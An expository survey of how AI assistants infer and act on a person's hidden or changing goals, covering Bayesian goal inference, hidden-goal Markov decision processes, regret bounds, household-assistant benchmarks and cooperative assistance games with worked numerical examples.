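# How an AI assistant can help a person whose goals are hidden or changing

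## Helping someone whose goal you cannot see

An AI assistant, whether a robot or a language model, often has to act before it knows what a person wants. Researchers mostly study this problem in small settings, where they can check whether the help was useful. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2026) uses a kitchen, where a person and a robot take turns, one step each, to prepare one of 30 dishes, and only the person knows which. Suppose the person starts by taking nuts from the shelf. Nuts go into some of the salads on the list and some of the parfaits, which are layers of yogurt and oats in a glass. The robot now has to fetch something. Lettuce would help with a salad and yogurt with a parfait, but the wrong choice would clutter the counter. A spoon is fairly safe in either case, but fetching it saves the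 person very little work.

The robot in this scene is the assistant, the agent that helps but cannot see the goal. The goal is what the person wants from the task, here a particular finished dish. In many experiments the "person" is a program, so researchers can run thousands of trials cheaply.

### A decision problem with one hidden part

The standard mathematics for acting step by step under uncertainty is the Markov decision process, which grew out of operations research in the 1950s. The state is everything that matters at a given moment, which in the kitchen includes which ingredients are out, what is in the bowl and whether the stove is on. The actions are what the agent can do, such as gathering, pouring or blending, and each action leads to possible next states with certain probabilities. The reward is a number for each step, for instance +1 for fetching something the recipe needs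 and −1 for fetching something it does not. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. "Markov" refers to the simplifying assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on earlier ones. Solving the process means finding the policy with the highest expected total reward. The value of an action is the total reward an agent can expect if it takes that action and acts well afterwards.

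All of this assumes that the agent can see the whole state. In a partially observable Markov decision process, some of the state is hidden, so the agent has to choose based on everything it has observed so far. It can summarize that history as a belief, which assigns a probability to each possibility for the hidden part. *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) treats assistance as the special case in which only the goal is hidden. The robot sees the shelf, the bowl and every move the person makes, but doesn't know which dish they are making. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026) models conversation in a similar way. The hidden part is the user's intent, the observations are the user's messages, and the reward depends on how well the model's answer matches that intent.

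### From one action to a belief

Every time the person does something, the assistant can revise its belief. It takes the probability it had for each goal, multiplies it by the probability that a person with that goal would have acted this way, and rescales the results so that they add up to one. This is Bayes' rule:

new belief in goal g = (probability of the action under g × old belief in g) ÷ (the same product, summed over all goals)

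Suppose the assistant thinks the person is equally likely to be making a salad or a parfait, so each has probability 0.5. The person then takes down a bowl, an action with probability 0.8 if the dish is a salad and 0.2 if it is a parfait. Multiplying each dish's probability by the probability of the action gives 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 for salad and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 for parfait. These sum to 0.5, so the new probability of salad is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8. A second action with the same probabilities would raise it to about 0.94. An action that is equally probable under both goals, as picking up the nuts might be, would not change it.

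Ghose and colleagues run the same update over all 30 dishes, each starting with a probability of one in thirty. For each dish, they average the probability of an action over a set of plausible ways to make it, because a cook can make the same salad in many orders.

The 0.8 and the 0.2 have to come from somewhere. They come from a human model, the assistant's account of how a person with a given goal would act. The most common one assumes that people are noisily rational: they usually do what serves their goal, and the worse an option is, the less often they take it. In symbols,

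P(action) ∝ exp(β × value of the action for the person's goal)

where ∝ means "proportional to" and β is a number, zero or larger, for how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 the person acts at random. As β goes to infinity the person takes only the best actions. Suppose the choice is between a bowl and a glass, and that to someone making a salad the bowl is worth 1 and the glass 0, with the values reversed for a parfait. A β of about 1.4 then gives the salad-maker a probability of 0.8 of taking the bowl, which is the figure in the example. With β = 3 it would be 0.95, and the same glimpse of a bowl would have moved the belief from 0.5 to 0.95.

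β is how rational the assistant assumes the person to be, and it determines how much the assistant infers from a single action. If β is too high, the assistant treats one slip of the hand as near-proof of what the person wants. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) reports that overestimating β is especially harmful when a system is trying to infer a person's goals. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, prove that when an action is among the best for two goals, the assistant stays uncertain which one the person has, however high β is.

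Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, mention in the model's favour that a single parameter, β, covers the range from random to perfect choice, and that one can read the formula as describing a chooser for whom deliberation takes energy. But they think the model is too simple. People misjudge small probabilities, weigh losses more heavily than gains and respond to how a choice is framed, and these are consistent biases rather than random errors. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* is more hopeful, and argues that a noisily rational model can approximate many such biases if the system learns β instead of fixing it in advance. Some assumption about people is hard to avoid because, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out, behaviour alone cannot rule out even the absurd hypothesis that a person is working against their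 own wishes.

### Four difficulties

A person making a salad knows what the dish will be, but the assistant does not. More evidence will usually identify the dish, but dishes share many steps, so the steps that distinguish them may come late. Ghose and colleagues generated 300,000 valid action sequences for their 30 recipes and trained a neural network on most of them. The network named the right dish for about 84 percent of the rest, and the researchers attributed its errors to the overlap between recipes. This overlap makes it hard to decide when to help. As *MindZero* (2026) explains, an assistant that waits for certainty has little left to help with, while one that commits early may work toward the wrong goal and then have to change course.

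A goal can also be vague to the person who holds it. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "I want a sweet, healthy breakfast", which could mean fruit oatmeal or a fruit parfait. The speaker may not have decided between them. In *UserBench* (2025), a test environment for language-model agents, simulated users start with a loose request and reveal their preferences gradually, on the grounds that people often make a request before they have fully worked out what they want. *Goals as a Representational Layer for Human–AI Collaboration* (Molinaro, Tankelevitch and colleagues, 2026) adds that people discover some of their objectives only by acting, and leave out others that they later recognise as important.

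People can be wrong about their own wishes, too. *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026) gave people descriptions of emails and examined when they would want an AI to draft a reply. Their choices depended on the effort of composing the message and not on its urgency, though the participants did not see it that way. Predictions based on the pattern of their choices were right 61.3 percent of the time, against 57.7 percent for predictions based on their stated preferences. The gap is small and the emails were hypothetical, but the result casts some doubt on simply asking people what they want. It also casts some doubt on the belief update, which assumes that there is a definite goal for the probabilities to settle on.

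A person may also change goals partway through a task. In *I've Changed My Mind* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025), someone who has been making a salad picks up chocolate, which belongs in none of the salads. Ghose and colleagues note that most earlier work assumes the goal stays fixed. This assumption makes the simple update slow to correct after a switch. After three actions that each favour salad by 0.8 to 0.2, the assistant's belief in salad is above 0.98. If the person then switches to a parfait, three equally clear actions in the other direction only bring the belief back to even odds, and the assistant fetches lettuce for most of that time. Some other updates allow for a switch. A changed goal is a different problem from a vague one, because some of the earlier evidence becomes misleading, whereas evidence about a vague goal usually stays good as the goal takes shape.

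The fourth difficulty remains even when both partners know the goal. Two cooks who know that dinner is a salad can still both reach for the knife, or both stand back and wait, because they lack a convention. *ConventionPlay* (Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin, 2026) describes a convention as a feature of joint behaviour that is enough for partners to coordinate once both know it. Its example is driving on the right, which keeps cars from colliding even though no driver knows where the others are going. Driving on the left would work equally well, but a mixture would cause collisions. Each partner settles on one of several workable conventions, as *On the Critical Role of Conventions in Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (2021) describes. Nothing in the rules of the task makes them settle on the same one, so two competent partners can do badly together.

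Some evidence suggests that people rely on conventions that AI agents do not share. *The Convention Gap* (2026) examined a cooperative card game in which each player sees their partner's cards but not their own, and compared the results of plays with those predicted from the literal information available to the player. Pairs of people did 26.2 percentage points better than predicted, people with AI partners did 16.4 points better, and pairs of AI agents did 0.6 points worse. An agent that scores well with copies of itself may therefore have learned very little about playing with a person.

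### Why predicting a person is not helping one

An assistant that predicts a person's next move and makes it for them can be of little help when it cannot see their goal. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a version of the building game Minecraft, where the assistant helps to build a house whose plan only the person can see. A simulated builder needed 245 actions alone and 240 with an assistant that predicted the builder's next move and acted when it was confident, much as code-completion tools do. With an assistant trained to maximise the reward that the two partners share, the builder needed 179. With one trained to imitate an expert human helper, the builder needed 241. Real participants rated the imitator's helpfulness at 1.7 out of 5, the assistant trained on the shared reward at 3.1, and a human expert at 4.0.

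The predictor does badly because the most useful thing for a helper to do is often something the person is not about to do. While the builder puts up one part of the house, the assistant can finish the roof. The penalty for mistakes also matters. In the kitchen example, where a needed item earns +1 and an unneeded one earns −1, fetching lettuce earns 0.6 on average if the assistant assigns salad a probability of 0.8. At even odds the average is zero, so fetching lettuce is no better than standing still.

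A system can also predict correctly and then fail to act on the prediction. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, call the ability to predict others "literal" theory of mind and the ability to adapt to them "functional" theory of mind. They had language models play 100 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that always made the same move. One version of Llama 2 predicted that move 96.8 percent of the time but scored 0.97 points per round less than the best reply would have, about the same as random play.

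Those models are now very old, but Juneja, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *EnactToM*, found a similar gap in early 2026 models that had to work together in a simulated house with private information and few messages. On the harder half of the tasks, seven models averaged 45 percent on questions about what their partners knew, and none completed any task in all three attempts. Requiring three successes in a row exaggerates the gap somewhat, because it is a strict test. GPT-5.4, for example, completed 3.3 percent of individual attempts. The gap can also run the other way, so a test of either ability is a poor guide to the other. On the standard tasks, Gemini-Pro completed 39 percent of attempts but scored only 27.5 percent on the questions.

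### Five views and five questions

There are five main views of what the assistant should do. The first is to infer the person's goal and take the action with the highest expected reward, given what the assistant believes about the goal. The second treats help as a two-player "assistance game", in which the person and the assistant share a reward that depends on something only the person knows. The third is to keep the person's options open by favouring actions that leave them with more influence over what happens next, so the assistant need not guess the goal. The fourth is to train the assistant with many different partners, in the hope that it will work well with new ones. The fifth is to let the person say what they want. The assistant can use the person's actions to interpret loose instructions, as in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided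 Inverse Planning* (2024), or ask a question when the answer is worth the interruption, as Ghose and colleagues propose.

These views can be combined, and often are, but they pull apart on five questions:

- How good must the assistant's model of people be? Goal inference and assistance games both lean on one heavily.
- How much can the assistant learn from a few examples, given that a new partner will not sit through thousands of practice rounds?
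- Can it notice that the goal has changed, and decide which of the earlier evidence still counts?
- What if the help changes what the person wants? Molinaro and colleagues note that working with generative AI may itself shape the goals people form.
- Do the results hold with real people, when so many of them come from programs that stand in for people?

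## First view: work out the goal, then help

People who know what they want usually show it in what they do. A cook takes down the ingredients for the dish, and someone looking for a file opens the folders that lead to it. Fern and colleagues base their account of assistance on this. They argue that an assistant will often learn the goal just by watching a person's first few actions, so it seldom has to act only to gather information.

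### The hidden-goal model

Fern and colleagues call their model a hidden-goal Markov decision process. It has the usual states, actions and rewards, plus a finite list of goals, a starting probability for each goal, and a policy for the person under each goal. The person draws a goal at the start of an episode and keeps it until the end. The person and the assistant then take turns, and the assistant may also pass. One can picture the model as a set of ordinary decision problems, one per goal, that look the same from outside. The assistant is in one of them and can tell which only from how the person behaves.

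The assistant repeats two steps. After the person acts, it updates its belief by Bayes' rule. Then it scores each of its own actions a in the current state s:

score(a) = sum over goals g of [belief in g × Q_g(s, a)]

Here Q_g(s, a) is the value that action a would have if the assistant knew the goal was g. The assistant takes the action with the highest score. When its belief is spread over goals that call for different help, it often passes.

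Each Q_g assumes a known goal, so the formula scores each move as if all doubt about the goal will be gone afterward. It therefore gives no value to the information the assistant would gain by asking the person a question. Fern and colleagues accept this simplification for the sake of speed. They think a little look-ahead would be enough to handle questions, but their experiments don't use any look-ahead.

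### Why the best help is hard to compute

To find the best policy, an assistant would have to plan for everything it might later learn. Fern and colleagues prove that this problem is PSPACE-complete, even when every action has only one possible outcome. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve using memory polynomial in the size of the problem, however long it takes. A PSPACE-complete problem is as hard as any in the class, and nobody knows an efficient way to solve one.

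The proof turns a logic puzzle into a job for an assistant. The puzzle has a row of switches and a list of conditions, such as "switch 1 is on or switch 4 is off". The person's secret goal is one of these conditions, chosen at random. The person and the assistant take turns setting the switches, and the person decides each setting by tossing a coin. The assistant gets a reward of 1 if the secret condition holds at the end. The assistant can be sure of this reward only if it has a strategy that satisfies every condition however the coins fall. Deciding whether such a strategy exists is a standard PSPACE-complete problem.

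In this puzzle, the assistant can't learn from a coin toss which condition matters, and it finds out only after every switch is set. Fern and colleagues call such cases "quite pathological" compared with the jobs a real assistant is likely to face. The theorem therefore doesn't refute their view where people's actions reveal their goals early, but it gives no guarantee there either, and they needed a narrower model to get one.

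### Offers that a person can ignore

In the helper-action model, the assistant has a matching offer for each action the person can take. For example, if the person is about to open a door, the assistant can open it first. For each state and goal, the person considers a set of actions acceptable. If the offer matches one of these actions, the person always takes it and gains a bonus of 1. Otherwise the person does something acceptable, and the useless offer carries no penalty. Fern and Tadepalli (2010) give autocomplete as an everyday example in *A Computational Decision Theory for Interactive Assistants*, which contains an earlier version of the theorems.

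Regret here is the bonus lost compared with an assistant that knows the goal. The person would never refuse that assistant's offers, so regret equals the number of refused offers.

Under the short-sighted rule, the assistant keeps a list of the goals that are still consistent with everything the person has done. For each possible offer, it adds up the starting probabilities of the listed goals that would lead the person to accept. It then makes the offer with the largest total, without planning any further ahead.

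Suppose the assistant offers door A, and the person refuses and opens door B. This rules out every goal under which A was acceptable, because the person would then have gone through A. The remaining goals are all ones under which B was acceptable. The rule chose A because the goals under which A was acceptable had at least as much total probability as those under which B was acceptable. The goals ruled out therefore had at least as much probability as the goals that remain, so each refusal removes at least half of the probability that was on the list.

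After n refusals, the remaining goals hold at most (1/2)ⁿ of the original probability. The true goal is always among them, so its starting probability p(g) is no larger than that. Rearranging gives

n ≤ log₂(1 / p(g))

and averaging over the goals gives

expected refusals ≤ sum over goals g of p(g) × log₂(1 / p(g))

The right-hand side is the entropy of the goal distribution, a standard measure, in bits, of the assistant's initial uncertainty about the goal. Fern and Tadepalli find the bound satisfying because a person would need about as many bits to transmit the goal directly in the most efficient code.

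If the user wants one of eight equally likely folders, and each refusal halves the number of folders still possible, the user refuses at most three offers, because log₂ 8 is 3. The halving depends on what the user does after refusing. A user who only says "no" to one folder after another could refuse seven times, but a user who refuses and then opens a different branch of the file tree rules out several folders at once.

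Arranging the same eight folders at the bottom of three two-way branches also shows how much room there is for improvement. At every branch the target is equally likely to be on either side, so any assistant is wrong half the time, and the expected number of refusals over three branches is 1.5. Fern and colleagues show more generally that in some problems no policy can keep the expected regret below half the logarithm of the number of goals. The short-sighted rule guarantees an expected regret of at most the full logarithm. They did not close the gap between these two bounds.

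The assistant may also start with the wrong probabilities. If it uses q(g) where the truth is p(g), the bound grows by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far q is from p:

expected refusals ≤ entropy of p + sum over goals g of p(g) × log₂(p(g) / q(g))

Suppose the user wants one of the eight folders half the time and the other seven equally often. The entropy is then about 2.4. An assistant that treats all eight as equally likely has a bound of 3, so not knowing the true odds raises the bound by 0.6 of a refusal. Assuming equal odds is still safe, because the user never refuses more than three times, whatever the true probabilities are. Confident mistakes can lead to more refusals. An assistant that gives the right goal a probability of 1 in 1,024 may need ten refusals to reach it, and if it gives the right goal a probability of zero, there is no bound.

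Finding the best policy for the helper-action problem is still PSPACE-complete if the world itself behaves randomly. But Fern and colleagues prove that the short-sighted rule achieves the best possible expected reward when the person has only one acceptable action in each state for each goal.

### Learning a new user, and three tests

To update its belief about the goal, the assistant needs the person's policy, which a new assistant doesn't know. It could estimate the policy by counting how often the person takes each action in each state for each goal, but it would have too few observations for a long time. Fern and colleagues instead start by assuming that people are nearly rational. They solve the task as if no assistant existed, which gives the value of every action for every goal, and convert these values into probabilities with the noisily rational formula. The assistant treats the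 probabilities as imaginary observations and adds the real ones to them.

Suppose the stock for someone making a salad contains ten imaginary actions, eight with the bowl and two with the glass. If the user reaches for the glass five times in a row while making salads, the tally becomes eight to seven, and the probability of the bowl falls from 0.8 to about 0.53. A larger stock would make the assistant slower to adjust to an unusual user but less easily misled by a few odd actions.

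Twelve computer science graduate students tried the assistant in two small games. In the first, a player crossed a grid of 49 squares to fetch an item such as wood or gold, and had to open a door to enter each square. The assistant could open one door before each move. Over all trials, the best route without help would have taken 750 actions. Players needed 339 with an assistant that used its updated model of the user to estimate the value of its actions, an average saving of 55 percent. A version that used the original near-rational model for these estimates saved 51 percent, and opening doors at random would have saved 25 percent. Even an assistant given the goal would have saved only 78 percent, because the player always had to open the first door alone.

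The second game was set in a kitchen with eight recipes. The assistant could fetch, mix and heat, but not pour, because pouring is irreversible. The better of two versions cut the number of actions by 64 percent, from 3,188 to 1,175. The other version, which tended to wait until one recipe was much more likely than the rest, cut it by 54 percent.

These savings compare the players with a perfect unassisted player, so if anything they understate the help. The savings are weaker evidence for the learning method. In the door game, the advantage of the updated model was within the margin of error. The kitchen game had too many states for the researchers to update the model after every trial, so the assistant relied on the near-rational starting point. The two games therefore support that starting point, in tasks where acting sensibly is easy.

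The third test used records of 810 requests to open or save a file during real office work, in a hierarchy of 226 folders. The assistant suggested three folders and revised its suggestions after each click. A simulated user accepted any suggestion that shortened the path. Reaching the right folder took 1.23 clicks on average, compared with 1.37 for an existing folder predictor and about 2.6 for the ordinary Windows dialogue. The existing predictor made suggestions only once and considered only folders the user had visited before and the folders above them. Most of the gain over Windows came from this earlier predictor. Revising the suggestions and allowing for new folders each helped a little alone, and more in combination.

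### From eight recipes to a household

An assistant can check eight recipes one by one, but a household goal might be any mixture of objects, quantities and places. *Watch-And-Help* (Puig, Shu and colleagues, 2020) tested assistants on such goals in simulated apartments. An assistant watched a simulated person do a chore once, then helped with the same chore in another apartment. Its goal predictor did well on single chores but poorly when a goal combined two, such as putting away groceries and washing dishes. Of the items it predicted, 68 percent were right, and it found 64 percent of the items it should have.

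Three years later, Puig, Shu and colleagues (2023), in *NOPA*, took away the demonstration, so the assistant had to work out the goal while helping. The test had about 660 possible goals. A neural network can guess quickly among that many but makes mistakes in unfamiliar situations. Comparing the person's actions with a plan for each goal is more reliable but slow. NOPA uses the network to decide which goals are worth the slower check:

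1. The network compares the apartment at the start with the apartment now and proposes 20 goals.
2. For each proposal, a planner works out what a sensible person with that goal would do over the next 15 steps.
3. If the person does something that is not in the plan, the assistant drops the proposal.
4. When no proposals are left, or the 15 steps are over, the network proposes 20 more.

The surviving proposals also show how uncertain the assistant is. If all of them put two plates on a table, but half use the kitchen table and half the coffee table, the assistant can be fairly confident about the plates but not about which table. NOPA therefore considers intermediate steps as well as final goals. It scores each by multiplying the share of proposals that include it by the number of steps it would save the person, then subtracting the assistant's own effort and any extra disorder. In this example,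 the best choice may be to hand the plates to the person. If an object turns out to be unnecessary, the assistant can put it back.

NOPA sped up the simulated person more than any other method that had to guess the goal. It did significantly worse without the planning check, because false proposals from the network took longer to rule out. It helped less than an assistant that knew the goal. The simulated person took 2.29 times as many steps alone as with that assistant. Ten people then took the simulated person's place in ten of the tasks. The methods ranked in the same order, and NOPA's results did not differ significantly from those with the simulated person, although ten tasks are too few to exclude a sizeable difference.

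More recent work uses language models to guess the person's goal. *MindZero* keeps NOPA's method for choosing help but trains a small language model to list possible goals with their probabilities. Training rewards the model for proposing goals that would make the observed actions likely and for keeping several possibilities open, so it requires no record of what people really wanted. On the household test, a model with four billion parameters sped up the simulated person by 2.3 percent before training and 19.1 percent after. When the model could list only one goal at a time, the speedup was 10.3 percent.

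Larger models without this training had mixed results. In the household, Gemini-3-Flash gave a speedup of 17.7 percent and GPT-5.2 gave 9.4 percent. In a simpler grid world, neither gave any speedup, because their guesses about the goal changed so often that the assistant kept turning around and never picked anything up. Newer models have replaced both, and the experiment ran them without extended reasoning so that they could respond in real time. Still, the failure shows why the first view has the assistant keep a running belief about the goal. If it guesses afresh at every step, each guess can be reasonable, but the guesses can change too often to be useful for steering a robot.

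### When to step in

An assistant that has a belief about the person's goal still has to decide when that belief is strong enough to act on. In one common design, the assistant waits until its belief in one goal passes a threshold, then commits to that goal. The assistant in *Proactive Assistance Agent with Online Goal Recognition* (Shen, Hu and Zhang, 2026) never commits. It uses its current belief to estimate the expected saving from each possible piece of help and starts on the one with the highest, even while the goal is in doubt.

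Their test is a grid of locked rooms with coloured keys. In one example there are two possible destinations, and the person needs the blue key to reach the right one, which would take 17 steps without help. The assistant starts by treating both destinations as equally likely. The person's first steps lead toward the blue key, so the assistant raises the probability of the right destination to about 0.8. If opening the blue door saves six steps for that destination and none for the other, the expected saving is 0.8 × 6 = 4.8 steps. Picking up the key saves no steps by itself, so the assistant values it by the steps that opening the door will save. It fetches the key and unlocks the door, and the person arrives in 11 steps.

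Shen and colleagues compared five assistants on 500 such tasks, which took the person 40 steps on average without help. In a separate test, they made the simulated person move at random half the time.

| Assistant | Steps saved, with a person who plans perfectly | Steps to finish, with a person who moves at random half the time |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 143.8 |
| Takes the nearest key to the nearest door | 4.1 | 104.8 |
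| Weighs savings, but always holds all goals equally likely | 10.1 | 78.3 |
| Commits to a goal after six actions | 9.9 | 93.1 |
| Commits once a goal passes a threshold | 12.0 | 87.1 |
| Weighs savings by its current belief | 13.7 | 76.2 |

An assistant that learned nothing about the goal, and only worked out which doors would help on average, still achieved about three quarters of the best saving. With the erratic person, it was nearly as good as the full method and better than both assistants that committed to a goal. Inferring the goal is useful when the person's movements carry information about it, but committing to the wrong goal can be worse than not inferring one at all.

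The comparison puts the threshold design at somewhat of a disadvantage. The design committed to a goal once its probability was only five percentage points above an equal split, or 55 percent with two goals, and never reconsidered. A stricter threshold might have done better. The design still matched the full method when there were two possible goals, but fell behind when there were more. In these tests, every person was a program, the assistant could walk through walls, and its effort was not counted.

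### Where the assumptions give way

All of these methods need a set of possible goals. Bayes' rule cannot raise a probability from zero, so a method cannot infer a goal missing from the list, however plainly the person pursues it. Fern and colleagues took the list as given and suggested that a designer could often write one that was incomplete but useful. The folder test partly supports this, since adding folders that the user had never opened reduced the clicks. A language model can propose goals that nobody listed, but it then needs a way to judge which ones are plausible. *MindZero* found that a model rewarded for explaining the person's actions could score highly by putting every object in the house into the goal. The paper used a second language model to mark down unreasonable goals, and without that check the speedup fell from 19.1 to 17.0 percent.

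*Robots That Take Initiative* (2026) adds that goal-inference methods need a record of the goal behind each past action, and that they ignore habits. If someone makes coffee at eight every morning, a robot could have the cup ready, but it has no reason to if it uses the same goal probabilities all day. The second criticism is partly unfair to Fern and colleagues, whose assistant learns how often each user pursues each goal, though not how those frequencies depend on the time of day. Adding the hour to the state could address this, but would leave less data for each hour.

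The idea that help never harms is more doubtful. Fern and Tadepalli list Microsoft's "infamous Paperclip", the cartoon assistant in old versions of Office, among the systems that fit the helper-action model. That model assumes an unwanted offer does no harm, and many of the Paperclip's users would have disagreed. The bound can be adjusted for this kind of annoyance. If every refused offer also adds a fixed loss c, the expected loss is at most (1 + c) times the entropy. This adjustment doesn't cover help that changes the task, such as putting the milk in the wrong place, which makes new work for the person. Fern and colleagues acknowledge that even their own kitchen example falls outside the model, because the cook cannot ignore what the assistant does.

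*Watch-And-Help* measured this kind of harm. When Puig and colleagues gave a capable helper a random goal, it frequently undid what the simulated person had done, and the two came into conflict in 40 percent of episodes. Even when the helper inferred the goal, the simulated person finished fewer of the tasks that mixed two chores within the time limit, 88.6 percent with help compared with 95.4 percent alone, although the help made the work faster on average. Shen and colleagues designed an assistant that accounts for how its actions change the person's route, but it shortened only 65 percent of the tasks.

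The third assumption is that a person accepts good help. Some players in the door game always took the same path, whichever door the assistant had opened. If going up and going right are equally good routes to the gold, and the player goes right out of habit when the upper door is open, the short-sighted rule permanently rules out the gold as the goal. The practical assistant, which assumes only that people are noisily rational, just lowers the probability that the gold is the goal. It saved roughly half of the actions even for players who took indirect routes, so the method can still work when people are somewhat stubborn, even though the theorem no longer holds. It would have more trouble with a person whose behaviour departs further from the human model, or who switches goals midway.

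Real people can also make up for a bad assistant. In *Watch-And-Help*, twelve participants worked with the same kinds of helper as the simulated person. With the random-goal helper, they finished more tasks than the simulated person did. When they noticed the helper working against them on an item, they left that item for later and worked on the others, while the simulated person kept competing for it. The hidden-goal model leaves out this kind of adaptation because it assumes that the person follows a fixed policy and ignores the assistant's intentions, which Fern and Tadepalli concede may be unrealistic. Someone who knows that the assistant is watching might even choose actions that make their goal easier to infer.

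## Second view: treat help as a game for two players

The first view treats the person as part of the setting, with a fixed policy. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) argue in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that this leaves out much of what people do when they want help. In their example, quickly making a cup of coffee while a robot watches is a poor way to teach the robot. It would be better to explain the steps and show it where the spare supplies are, and the robot might ask what the button with the steam symbol does. The second view therefore makes the person a player, who can choose an action partly for what the assistant will learn from it.

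### The assistance game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define a game between a person and an assistant. It consists of:

- a set of states, which both players see;
- a set of actions for each player, and the probability of each next state given what both of them do;
- a goal θ, which the person sees and the assistant does not;
- a reward r(s, a_H, a_A; θ), which depends on the state s, the person's action a_H, the assistant's action a_A and the goal;
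- starting probabilities for the state and the goal, which both players know;
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which can make later rewards count for less.

Both players get the same reward at every step, so they have a single objective, the joint return:

J(π_H, π_A) = expected value of (r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …)

Here π_H and π_A are the policies of the person and the assistant, and r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps. The best pair of policies is the one with the highest J.

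The paper's title comes from inverse reinforcement learning, an older method that infers a reward from someone's behaviour. A robot that adopted the reward it inferred would try to get coffee for itself. In the game, the assistant earns its reward when the person gets the coffee. The definition doesn't require the person to teach or the assistant to learn, but both have a reason to, because the pair can earn more when the assistant knows the goal. CHAI (2020), the Berkeley research centre behind much of this work, defines the approach by this flow of information from person to machine during use and by the machine's lack of a fixed, known objective.

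### One planner in place of two players

If the person's policy never changes, the game becomes a problem for the assistant alone, with only the goal hidden, much as in Fern and colleagues' model. The game also makes it possible to choose the person's policy.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the assistance game is easier to solve than the general problem of choosing the best pair of policies for two agents who each see things the other doesn't. It is easier because the goal is the only thing that one player knows and the other does not. The general problem is NEXP-complete, and the known methods take doubly exponential time.

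The proof uses an imaginary coordinator that sees everything except the goal. At each step, the coordinator gives the assistant an action and the person a table such as "if you want a salad, take the bowl; if you want a parfait, take the glass". The person looks up their goal and takes the matching action. Since the coordinator wrote the table, it can learn something about the goal from that action and update its belief. The game thus becomes a problem for one planner, and the number of hidden states is only the number of visible states times the number of goals. The best assistant therefore needs to track only the current state and its belief about the goal.

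The single problem can still be enormous. With 30 dishes and ten possible actions, the coordinator has 10³⁰ tables to choose from at every step. Laidlaw and colleagues nevertheless trained their Minecraft assistant on a game of this type with over 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. A more basic difficulty is that no coordinator exists. The solution is the best two players could do if they agreed on everything beforehand, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that nobody can program a person to follow their half.

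Even so, the game changes what the assistant is trying to produce. *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later* describes the aim as a policy that helps the person, whereas earlier methods aimed at a correct reward and left acting on it to a separate stage. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) credits Shah and colleagues (2020) with showing that such an assistant can satisfy a person's preferences better than traditional reward learning does. For example, if soup and salad both need chopped tomatoes, a kitchen robot can chop them now and watch whether the person reaches for the spinach. A system that learns first and acts later would have to find out which dish the person wants before it started chopping. An assistant that plans learning and acting together can also judge which questions to ask, since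 a question is worth asking only if the answer would change what the assistant does.

### When it pays to teach

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use an example about office supplies to show that a person can gain by acting less than perfectly. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ lies between 0 and 1. The assistant starts by treating every value of θ as equally likely. The person makes two items while the assistant watches, and then the assistant works alone and can make either 90 of one item or 50 of each.

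Suppose θ is 0.49, so staples are worth slightly more. An expert who ignores the assistant makes two staples, which are worth 1.02 together. The assistant concludes that the person prefers staples, perhaps strongly, and makes 90 of them, worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each instead, their own work is worth only 1.00. But an assistant that takes this as a sign that the two values are close will make 50 of each, worth 50 in total, so the person loses 0.02 on their own work and gains 4.1 on the assistant's.

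The same calculation gives the range of θ for which making one of each is best. Making one of each leads to a total value of 51, and making two staples leads to 92 × (1 − θ), so one of each is better than two staples when θ is above 41/92, or about 0.45. By symmetry, θ must also be below 51/92, or about 0.55. The lone expert would make one of each only if θ were exactly 0.5.

A robot that expects expert behaviour gives people a reason to behave otherwise. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this with a simulated person who steered a robot around a grid, either as an expert or as a teacher, before the robot took over. In their example, the expert went straight to the most rewarding area and stayed there, so the robot learned little except where that area was. The teacher visited both of the rewarding areas. Over 500 randomly chosen reward functions, robots did better on every measure after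 the teacher's demonstrations than after the expert's. The teacher did best when the robot assumed the person was moderately rational. A robot that expects random behaviour learns nothing from a demonstration, and one that expects perfect behaviour has trouble distinguishing goals that have the same best route.

### Teaching by action, and reading it as teaching

Researchers call an action pedagogic if the person chooses it partly to inform the assistant. An assistant is pragmatic if it interprets the action as chosen in that way, and literal if it assumes the person was only trying to do the task. People often interpret each other pragmatically. For example, if a friend's only comment on a new restaurant is that the parking was easy, most people will infer that the friend didn't like the food.

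In the cooking task of *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), the person sometimes informs the robot by doing nothing. Waiting wastes a turn, but picking up any ingredient would be more likely to confuse the robot. Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017) work through such a case in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*. The person wants soup, but the robot believes the goal is salad. On the second turn the person waits. Someone who wanted salad would have added spinach, so a pragmatic robot infers soup and the two of them finish the meal. A literal robot sees the same moves but fails to infer soup, because it assumes the person is acting as if the robot already knew the recipe.

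Fisac and colleagues compared how often the pair cooked the right recipe out of four. In the literal version, the person also acted without considering what the robot would infer.

| How reliably the person picks the better option | Literal pair | Pedagogic person, pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 24% | 29% |
| β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Always | 71% | 100% |

A fairly reliable person (β = 5) who teaches does much better than a perfect one who does not. But in these simulations the person reasons exactly as the robot expects, so the results show the best the method can do.

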